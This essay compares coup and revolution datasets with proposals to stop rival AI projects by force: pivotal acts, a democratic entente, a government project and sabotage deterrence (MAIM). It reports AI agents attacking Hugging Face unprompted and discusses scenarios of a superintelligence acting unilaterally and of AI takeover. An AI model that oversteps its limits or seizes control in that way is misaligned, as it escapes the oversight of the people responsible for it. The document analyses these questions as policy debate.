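# What coups and revolutions show about plans to prevent AI takeover by force

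## The plans, the historical record and how the two are compared

In a forceful prevention plan, one actor uses coercion, sabotage or seizure of power to stop its rivals from building dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). The actor could be a company, a government or an alliance. It could launch a cyberattack on a rival's data centres, threaten war, or use a powerful AI system that follows its orders.

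People want such a thing partly because several companies and states are racing to build more capable AI, and a developer that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. If one unsafe system could be enough for a catastrophe, caution by most developers adds little safety. If ten projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe (the figures are invented), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent. Persuading all ten to stop might work, but it could easily take longer than building the unsafe system.

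The catastrophe these plans are meant to prevent is usually an AI takeover, in which an AI system, or a few people using one, gains control of a state or the world against the will of others. By this definition, a company that used its AI to disable every competitor and then kept control would be carrying out a takeover itself, even if it had set out to prevent one.

There are three main positions on how to prevent an AI takeover. Some people want the first developer with a safe and powerful AI to use it for a pivotal act, a single deliberate action that ends the danger from other AI projects. Others would rely on a state or alliance with a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI or weapons large enough to overpower all its rivals combined. Opponents of both plans think using force is too dangerous and want governments and developers to reach agreements that prevent a takeover.

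Nobody has carried out a forceful prevention plan against the world's AI developers, so there is no record of how such plans turn out. The nearest thing to evidence is the record of successful and failed attempts to take power by force or mass pressure. Political scientists have been counting those attempts for decades.

### Five kinds of event

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. For example, soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* (2022) counted this as the eighth coup in twelve months.

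In a self-coup, a leader who lawfully holds office illegally tries to gain extra powers or extra time in office. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) gives the example of Khaled el-Azm, who became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament, ruled by decree and then sought powers beyond those the constitution allowed.

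An armed campaign is an organised violent effort from outside the state to overthrow a government or win territory. A nonviolent campaign is a mass effort for the same aims through protest, strikes and non-cooperation. The Philippines had both within about ten years, and Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare them in *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* (2011). The communist New People's Army spread to every region of the country but never took power. Then in 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos claimed to have won an election, contradicting independent monitors' counts. His opponent Cory Aquino led a rally of two million people, Filipinos went on strike and withdrew their money from state-controlled banks, and American military helicopters flew Marcos to Hawaii. A nonviolent campaign and a coup can be hard to tell apart, and in this case a faction of the army also rebelled, while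 unarmed crowds, including nuns and priests, surrounded its barracks to keep loyal troops away.

A social revolution is the overthrow of a regime from below, followed by a rapid remaking of the state and social order. In April 1975 the Khmer Rouge, a communist rebel army, drove out the Cambodian government of Lon Nol. The Khmer Rouge leader, Pol Pot, then began what *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) calls a "radical, peasant-Communist revolution". The Khmer Rouge takeover was also an armed campaign. An event can be both, because "armed campaign" describes how the rebels fought and "social revolution" describes what they did with the country afterwards.

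### The lists and their rules

Powell and Thyne compiled their list of coups from 14 older lists. After merging overlapping entries, they checked the remaining 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and other sources and rejected nearly two-thirds. For 171 they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 involved no open attempt to take control and were mostly plots and rumours, 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting, and 52 were self-coups. Most of the rejections came from differences in definition, as Powell and Thyne stress, and the older lists served their own purposes well enough. With a few additions, the final list has 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010.

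An attempt on this list succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne call the one-week threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They considered a stricter test, which would count a coup as successful only if the plotters installed a government of their own choosing. They dropped it because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. Coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom, and some may mean it. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the leaders held elections and barred soldiers from standing.

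The seven-day rule is easy to apply, and Powell and Thyne still use it. After an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they added it to their list provisionally and promised to code the outcome within a week. They also announced substantial revisions to the whole list, so any total quoted from it should include the version.

The University of Illinois hosts a broader collection, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. It covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which are plots that were never put into action. Its definition of a coup is looser in almost every respect. According to the Cline Center's statement *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), the plotters may come from outside the government, self-coups count, and the target may be the top level of any branch of government. A coup succeeds if the plotters seize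 or remove the target's authority, and the statement gives no minimum number of days that this must last.

These differences determine whether some events enter the record. The Cline Center classed the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup, partly a self-coup attempt by President Trump and partly an attempt by dissidents, because the authority under attack was Congress's power to certify the election. Powell and Thyne require an attempt to unseat the chief executive, so their definition excludes it. Two days after the storming, the Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) left the classification open and noted that no universally accepted definition of a coup exists.

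Researchers also keep revising these lists' record of the past. The Cline collection had 975 events in December 2022. The Cline Center has since added 186, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had rejected and 47 from another coup dataset, Colpus. The number of conspiracies rose by 93, half of the total increase.

The main source on campaigns is Chenoweth and Stephan's dataset of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, more than a hundred of them nonviolent. Nearly all sought to remove a regime, expel an occupier or secede, though there are a few exceptions, such as the struggle against apartheid. Chenoweth and Stephan left out military coups. They count a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its stated goal within a year of the peak of its activities and its own actions had a discernible effect on the result. The Greek resistance, for example, does not count as a full success, because it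 was the Allied victory that drove the Nazis out of Greece.

### How Venezuela's coup both failed and succeeded

In April 2002 the Venezuelan high command removed President Hugo Chávez, and Pedro Carmona became interim president. Carmona promised elections in which he would not run, but he also dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court, which lost him the support he needed. Chávez's supporters surrounded the presidential palace and Carmona resigned. Chávez had been out of power for just under two days, according to *Ousted from Office for 47 Hours* (2022) from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

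The plotters held power for two days, less than the seven required by Powell and Thyne's rule, so under that rule the coup failed. Under the Cline Center's rule as worded, it succeeded, because the plotters removed the president's authority and put someone else in his place. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Venezuelans defend against coup attempt, 2002* treats the mass rallies for Chávez's return as a separate, successful campaign.

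The lists can also differ on longer coups. Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month. Powell and Thyne would therefore count a junta that fell on its tenth day as a success, while Marshall and Marshall would count it as a failure.

Even a month would be a very low bar for a forceful prevention plan, which works only if the rivals stay stopped for as long as the danger lasts, and that could be decades. A success in a coup dataset shows that somebody seized power and kept it for a while, but it is almost no evidence of whether they achieved what they wanted power for.

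### From past cases to an estimate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and is used as a starting estimate for a new case. Suppose there have been 100 plots against governments. The police break up 40 before anyone moves, and of the 60 that go ahead, 30 succeed. Someone who relies on newspapers that report only the 60 attempts would calculate a base rate of 50 per cent. For a plotter who is still planning, the right figure is 30 per cent, because the police may still break up the plot.

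The gap between the two figures is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people observe differ systematically from the ones they don't. In the real data, leaving conspiracies out of the Cline totals raises the share of successes from about 41 to about 54 per cent. Including them also causes problems, because some plots stay secret forever. Governments invent or exaggerate others to justify repression, which is one of Powell and Thyne's reasons for excluding all conspiracies.

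Chenoweth and Stephan face the same problem with nonviolent campaigns. A movement that the police crush in its first week is rarely recorded, so their list may lean towards movements that did well. They showed the list to experts and asked specifically about missing failures. They also argue that the bias affects violent campaigns just as much, since many small insurgencies go unrecorded too. That is plausible, but they don't measure it, and they selected the two kinds of campaign differently. One of their main sources for armed campaigns includes only conflicts with at least a thousand battle deaths, while the nonviolent campaigns came from the scholarly literature on protest movements. Nobody knows whether these two selection methods exclude early failures at the same rate.

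Choosing a reference class is probably the harder problem. Coups are now mostly "limited to the poorest countries in the world", Axios reported in 2022, and they tend to happen amid civil wars or severe security threats. Of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts, 169 took place in Africa and only 12 in Europe. A leading AI company or a great power doesn't look much like a faction of officers in a poor country at war, but narrowing the class to closer matches soon leaves almost no cases. If Powell and Thyne reclassified one European attempt as a success or a failure, the European success rate would change by about eight percentage points, compared with about a fifth of a point for the worldwide rate.

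A plan for one state to stop another state's AI projects looks more like a foreign intervention than a coup, and Powell and Thyne exclude cases in which foreigners were the main actors. Marshall and Marshall separately list eight governments that fell to invading forces between 1946 and 2018, including Idi Amin's in Uganda in 1979 and Saddam Hussein's in Iraq in 2003. That is a small sample, and because it includes only governments that fell, it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

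### What counts as a good outcome and as a disaster

The comparison needs a separate standard for what happens to a country after someone takes power. A good outcome means competitive elections within about five years and no mass killing. A disaster means mass killing of civilians or a lasting closed dictatorship, one that allows no real contest for power. Many cases will be neither, such as a junta that rules for eight years, kills few people and then gives up power.

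The comparison measures the harm done by taking power. Someone who expects humans to go extinct unless power is taken might accept very great harm, even a dictatorship, and no count of past coups can show that this expectation is wrong.

Both thresholds are choices, and other people could reasonably choose differently. A limit of ten years instead of five would include slower transitions. "Mass killing" needs a minimum number of deaths, and fewer regimes would meet a higher minimum. The result also depends on when observation ends. Mauritania's 2005 coup passes the five-year test because it led to elections well within that time, but the army took power again in 2008.

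## The case for one decisive act by the first safe developer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the best-known case for a pivotal act. He expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone unless its developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. He thinks this is very hard, and that one developer's success would not be enough to remove the danger, because others would still be building their own systems.

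### From one safe system to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out much of his reasoning in a 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about alignment. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky said that in the best case, only a few developers will have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they can agree not to scale it up to a dangerous level. After that, he said, too many people will have the code, and any one of them could scale it too far.

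In 2022 Yudkowsky gave another estimate, that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. He argued that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Even if all the big companies held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Yudkowsky doesn't derive these numbers from anything, but his argument holds even if they are off by a few years, as long as rivals catch up faster than governments can agree to stop them.

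Yudkowsky thinks a careful developer can't end the danger by building only weak AI. Such an AI may be safe, but so is a sponge, and neither would stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. People can't stop every other project with the abilities they already have, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. An AI that changes this has to do things its developers couldn't have worked out for themselves, and such an AI is dangerous if its alignment fails.

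So the first careful developer has to use a dangerous system for something big enough to "flip the gameboard", as Yudkowsky put it, before the others catch up. Of the acts that would be enough, he wants the one that a system can most easily be aligned to carry out. In 2022 he wrote that he would take an AGI that did the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, since he considered the alternative close to certain death for everyone. For someone who believes that, evidence that seizures of power usually end badly is a weak objection, and evidence that they usually fail would matter more.

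Ngo asked whether the act could be to have AI make progress on alignment faster than people can, which would be much gentler because it involves no attack on anyone. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he would rather keep a superintelligence away from both. Ngo suspected that an AI could come to understand the world far better than people do without pursuing goals in it. If he is right, developers could get a lot of help with alignment before their systems became dangerous, and the case for force would be weaker, though a careless developer could still ignore the help. Yudkowsky thinks the abilities needed for understanding the world and for pursuing goals in it overlap too much to be trained separately, just as a system trained to drive red cars would also be able to drive blue ones.

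### What "burn all GPUs" means

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train most AI models. He doesn't propose doing this and has called it unrealistic. He imagines an AI designing swarms of tiny machines that destroy the chips. The machines would have to work all over the planet without hurting people or damaging anything else. Aligning an AI well enough for that would be harder than aligning it for the easiest pivotal act he can think of.

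Yudkowsky uses the example of shutting down every GPU in the world to indicate scale, calling it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to keep somebody else from destroying the world within the next few years. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking how each one would align a system that could do this. He says many of them work only for systems too weak to do it.

It also lets him discuss acts that most people would find outrageous. When people are shocked by the GPU example, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't plan to do it. In the conversation with Ngo, he said he had a different act in mind, one that would be easier to align an AI to perform but just as far outside acceptable politics. He did not say what it was, so nobody else can judge whether it would work. One sceptical commenter wrote that outsiders have to allow some chance that he is deluding himself.

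Yudkowsky gave another reason in 2022, in a reply to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes pivotal acts. Critch had sketched a future in which many institutions and states together make the world safe, partly with a network of devices that shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". A plan can sound gentle just because nobody has spelled out the coercion in it. That's a good point, but it also applies to the act Yudkowsky prefers, since he won't describe it.

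Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, offered a milder example in which developers use AGI to run fast, accurate simulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers could then monitor the world's AI projects and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. Critics often object that anyone able to do this would already have superhuman AI, and so would face the original danger first.

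### Why not leave it to governments?

Many of the defences were replies to Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Critch thinks that just planning such an act would make rivals more frightened and reckless, and that a company could instead show outsiders what its AI can do and get their help with regulation. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI lab to shut down the others by force, but he added that the leading labs did not seem to agree with them.

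John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch had listed the costs of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing that approach with the alternative, which is getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act together. Wentworth thinks the alternative is much harder, and that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how everyone else would react.

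Suppose, using invented figures, that the governments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing it and a lone developer had a 1 in 10 chance. If hostility from rivals halved the developer's chance, it would be 50 times as likely to succeed as the governments. But Wentworth gave no calculation for the real case, and the chance of carrying out the act is only part of what matters. A developer that is wrong about its own AI could cause the catastrophe it is trying to prevent, and rivals scared into racing could cause it before the developer is ready.

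Wentworth's evidence about governments was gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more virulent or transmissible. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts that experts had been arguing about the risks for decades when Covid turned the subject into a political fight. Wentworth wrote that the world had not banned the research despite plenty of ideas for regulation and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He considers this an easier problem than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to continue. This suggests that a demonstration of dangerous AI might not get governments to act together either. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which should be "vastly simpler".

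Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth had asked a good question that nobody had answered. As a possible answer, he suggested that what governments do might depend heavily on who happens to hold which office, which would make gain-of-function research just one sample among many. In that case, he wrote, somebody should collect more examples and work out a base rate.

The example is also weaker now than it was in 2022. The US government has since restricted sales of AI-training chips to China, a costly measure that one commenter thought had no equivalent for gain-of-function research. It has also issued an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, which Simon Wain-Hobson discusses in *Biosomething*. But these are the actions of one government, and Wentworth was asking how all the major governments would act together.

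A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argued that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they are worried about AI and most organisations aren't. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. The commenter also agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm.

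### Acting if the chance arises

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, defended a narrower position. He agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act is probably a bad idea. But if a developer discovers that its AI could stop all the others, he argued, it should conclude that its rivals are close behind, that AI is improving very fast, and that regulation has failed, since it didn't stop this developer. Alexander wants a norm that a good person in that position takes the opportunity. He doesn't think this norm would speed up the race, because bad people who want power will take it regardless, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first.

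Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic. They are also hard to apply, because rival developers can't be sure of each other's intentions. He was more concerned that someone might act without being sure their own AI was aligned, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to systematically misjudge this risk. One reason is that when several teams estimate the risk, the first to act will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, even if the teams are right on average.

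Bensinger goes further than Alexander and wants AI developers to plan for a pivotal act well in advance. He thinks one will probably be necessary, and that a team that rushes into it at the last minute is much more likely to cause a disaster than one that has thought about it for years. He argues that treating the subject as taboo means giving up on every future in which humanity needs such an act.

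Bensinger also doubts that history counts for much here. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit challenged people to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Kulveit argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, and that a heroic intervention only rarely saves one. Bensinger replied that AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, so classing it as a "complex event" and looking up how complex events usually go discards nearly all the information we have about it.

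Bensinger could say the same about a comparison with coups. A badly chosen reference class can mislead, but this doesn't show that a pivotal act would go well. If we can learn nothing from past cases, his side has only its theory of how AGI will behave, which Kulveit and Ngo dispute.

### The day after

A commenter asked Wentworth what the team would do after successfully destroying every rival's chips. The commenter expected every government on Earth to treat the team as an enemy, destroy it unless it could defend itself, then rebuild the chip factories and race harder than before. The team would therefore need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies. To keep society from collapsing, the team would also have to become the government or win over the existing ones. An AI that can do all this safely doesn't seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one, although a pivotal act was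 supposed to be attractive because it required less.

A defender replied that destroying the chips would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new chips. The defender added that the act might be possible without military power and without angering governments, since an AI might change people's minds with propaganda. The commenter answered that a team steering the whole world this way would still be a world government.

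A reader asked Yudkowsky a similar question, expecting the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate its AGI. He answered that a team able to find and destroy chips anywhere could probably destroy other things too, or credibly threaten to. That power might keep the team out of prison. But if the team kept using threats to restrain governments, it would be carrying out an AI takeover itself.

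Yudkowsky admitted that he had no political plan. He could not see any of the big AI companies or their governments knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a closed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. A reader doubted that Singapore would be strong enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI and have a legal grievance over the property it had destroyed. Yudkowsky counts such problems as part of the difficulty of the act, which has to include whatever prevents a collapse immediately afterwards.

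Even if the team survives, a few people will have enormous control over everyone's future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, agrees that such a group must not decide how that future goes. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one. He wants the team to end the immediate danger, make no lasting decisions, and then pass the question of what to do with the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place 2,000 years ago.

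Soares is fairly optimistic about this part, because once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, there is time to study the options. He expects that most people competent enough to align an AGI will also be sane enough to give up the power it brings, and all the serious alignment researchers he knows of want to avoid imposing their own values. But the first team to align an AGI may consist of other people, and he names nobody who could hold it to a promise to give up power. Coup leaders have often made similar promises, with results as different as those in Mauritania and Venezuela.

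### The argument after GPT-5

In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI pulls far ahead of the rest. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* restates the problem for a world where AI follows human orders and improves more slowly. In that world, stopping all other projects would be "risky or bloody". But if no one stops them, AGI spreads to many owners, and each has a reason to attack first because the first attacker will probably win.

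In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people, and some of them went back to expecting a sudden jump, in which a single system with little computing power quickly improves itself until it has no rivals. *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, by a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about AI risk, considers what should happen in that case. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, and "foom" is the sudden jump.) It argues that the old proposal pays too much attention to chips and too little to people. People would build new chips and rebel against a ban that nobody had explained to them, so the AI would have to suppress humanity forever.

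In the alternative, a "gentle foom", the superintelligence shows what it can do, explains the danger and how to regulate it, harms nobody and switches itself off. Humanity then decides whether to regulate AI. This avoids the permanent suppression but gives up the guarantee that made a pivotal act attractive. A government could watch the demonstration and carry on developing AI, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning one such government would be enough to cause the disaster that the pivotal act was meant to prevent.

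MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a halt.

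## The case for a state or alliance using an AI lead to stop rivals

If a private team disabled every rival's chips, the world's governments would pursue it. A government that did the same would at least not have to fear its own police, and it would already have an army, spies and courts. An elected government also has some claim to act on its citizens' behalf. So some people who want an AI lead used against rivals think states should hold it. Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner have each described how democracies could win the contest for advanced AI, while Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have described how states could prevent one another from winning it.

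### Amodei's entente

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good AI could do in medicine and for the poor. But he saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy in the same way, because better propaganda and surveillance help dictators. He therefore wanted democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives, and proposed an "entente strategy" to achieve this.

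In this strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition uses its lead to gain what Amodei calls "robust military superiority" (the stick), and offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports it (the carrot). He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition than having to "fight a superior foe".

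The coalition's members consent to all this, but the last holdouts agree only because they would lose a war. That makes the entente a forceful prevention plan, though a much milder one than destroying the world's chips. Amodei doesn't say what the coalition should do if a nuclear-armed state rejects its incentives and defies its threats. He also identifies rivals mainly by whether they are authoritarian, so a careless American company would be on the coalition's side. Yudkowsky would stop anyone whose AI might be unsafe.

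Amodei hopes the democracies can then keep their advantage, an outcome he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hopes that dictatorships will weaken from within once the coalition can get uncensored information and AI to their citizens. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. In effect, foreign powers would be helping nonviolent campaigns in other countries, whose governments would probably treat this help as an attack.

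Amodei restated the plan in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. He now writes of "mutual defense" instead of military superiority, but a country outside the coalition might not notice much difference. In the same essay, he estimates that a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

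Amodei also worries that a government inside the coalition could entrench itself with a fully automated drone army, which might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse. He suggests giving courts or a legal panel an off switch and banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or to companies, and from governments he fears a self-coup. The leader attempting it could use the weapons the coalition had built against its rivals. The safeguards would have to be ready before the weapons, and a coalition in a hurry might not manage that.

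### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024, after he raised security concerns. Two months later he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he expected AI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year after AGI. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that the United States would then be lucky to be in an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party rather than an all-out war.

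His military argument starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years brought total dominance over an army of similar size. *AGI as National Security*, a reader's notes on the essay, explains how superintelligence could produce a bigger lead by compressing a century of progress into years. Sensor networks and drone swarms might then neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons. A lot depends on this last step, because if the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, even a very large lead in AI might not make it give up its own AI projects.

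Aschenbrenner wants the US government to run the AI project, with a sane chain of command, a coalition of democracies and a non-proliferation regime that keeps others from building the same technology. The first target is China. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he feared that China might set up a stable global totalitarian regime if it built the technology first. Allies would consent to the plan by joining the coalition, but rivals would have no say. Non-proliferation has no natural end date, so the coalition would have to keep its lead for as long as newcomers might try to catch up.

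The lead is also meant to give a country time to make its AI safe. A country a year or two ahead has time to stop and fix a problem with its AI, which a country only a month or two ahead does not. But this works only if the fix takes less time than the lead lasts. Aschenbrenner thought that researchers might solve alignment in months. If he is wrong and it takes ten years, a two-year lead will run out long before the work is done.

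Dubach argues in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about governments have held up worse than his forecasts about computing and energy. Commercial deals and looser export controls have come instead of the security response he expected, and research on deceptive behaviour in AI has weakened his case for optimism about alignment. But he didn't expect the US government to act until around 2027, so the government project he predicted could still happen. So far the White House has been milder. Its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates putting outside evaluators inside AI companies rather than taking the companies over. Aschenbrenner has founded an AI investment fund that manages more than 1.5 billion dollars, according to Aalborg University.

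### Does Amodei still want the entente?

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he wrote that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

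Under his three-step plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without restraint. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

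Amodei has kept most of his earlier view. In the November essay he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Alex Shultz (2026) recounts in a critical article for *Hard Reset*. But in 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale up quickly and isolate its adversaries until they gave in, whereas he now wants it to slow down and seek China's cooperation before China has given in.

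These aims are hard to reconcile. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the democracies alone slowed down by a year, they could lose their whole lead. To keep it, they would need either China's agreement or export controls strict enough to slow China by about as much. Anthropic credits existing controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' substantial lead in computing power.

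Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years is too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would first pause research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing, and use "various strategies to slow down China".

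### Sabotage as deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a regime they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because these projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

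Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any capable state can sabotage the AI projects of whichever state is about to gain a decisive advantage, which could be the United States. States don't have to agree to anything, but each must believe the others' threats. If the threats work, no state gets a decisive advantage that it could abuse or would have to hand over afterwards.

That makes MAIM closer to deterrence than to a seizure of power. People who stage a coup want to hold office themselves, while a state that sabotages a rival's AI under MAIM only needs to stop the rival from winning. Carrying out the threat would still be prevention by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies, and both can involve ordinary competition and coercion.

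MAIM is also a prediction about what would happen to the other two plans. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, China would try to stop a coalition of democracies from building up the power to dictate terms to it. An American project might also be easy to sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing components could have Chinese "trojan horses" inside its data centres. Moving the supply chains to the US would take years, and most of the chips come from Taiwan.

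### Would a rival wait?

Deterrence works best when waiting is safe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a cyberattack has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a rival's AI project today but only a 20 per cent chance in a year, because the rival is improving its defences. A state that expects to have to attack eventually should then attack now, even though the rival might never have built anything dangerous. The entente makes this worse in one respect, because a government that expects to be on the losing side of an "eternal 1991" has little to gain by waiting.

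*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race because deterrence slows both sides down, but it raises a related problem with MAIM. AI may improve surveillance until covert sabotage is nearly impossible, and developers may make their systems very resistant to cyberattacks. The only threat left would then be missile strikes on data centres, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and his co-authors treat such strikes as a last resort, but that helps only while the gentler options still work. Companies have good reasons to close those options off, since security that blocks sabotage also protects their models from theft. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, was partly to improve the security around its model.

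States would also need to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run for a dangerous superintelligence may look from outside much like one for a better office assistant, and it may use the same buildings. A state that sets a low threshold for attacking will end up attacking ordinary businesses, while one that sets a high threshold may discover a bid for dominance too late, especially if AI has started to improve itself. A state hit by a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face attack could also mistake an accident for sabotage by a rival government. The White House and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help with accidents but wouldn't settle how far each side may go.

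Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, also questions how much a lead is worth. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks how a slightly better model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter as well. If a lead in AI isn't decisive, the entente can't force anyone to give up, but rivals also have less reason to attack it. The most dangerous case may be a lead that isn't decisive but that rivals believe soon will be.

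### Does the plan speed up the race?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that talk of an arms race is already lowering safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they compare this with the early nuclear age. Chauncey Starr, who helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb, later worked out how to decide whether nuclear power was safe enough. He recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks that people accept in everyday life. He thought that experts should measure such risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now make both judgements themselves and cite China as the reason for haste. They expect this to produce unreliable military systems that adversaries can exploit, which would weaken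 the country that the race was supposed to protect.

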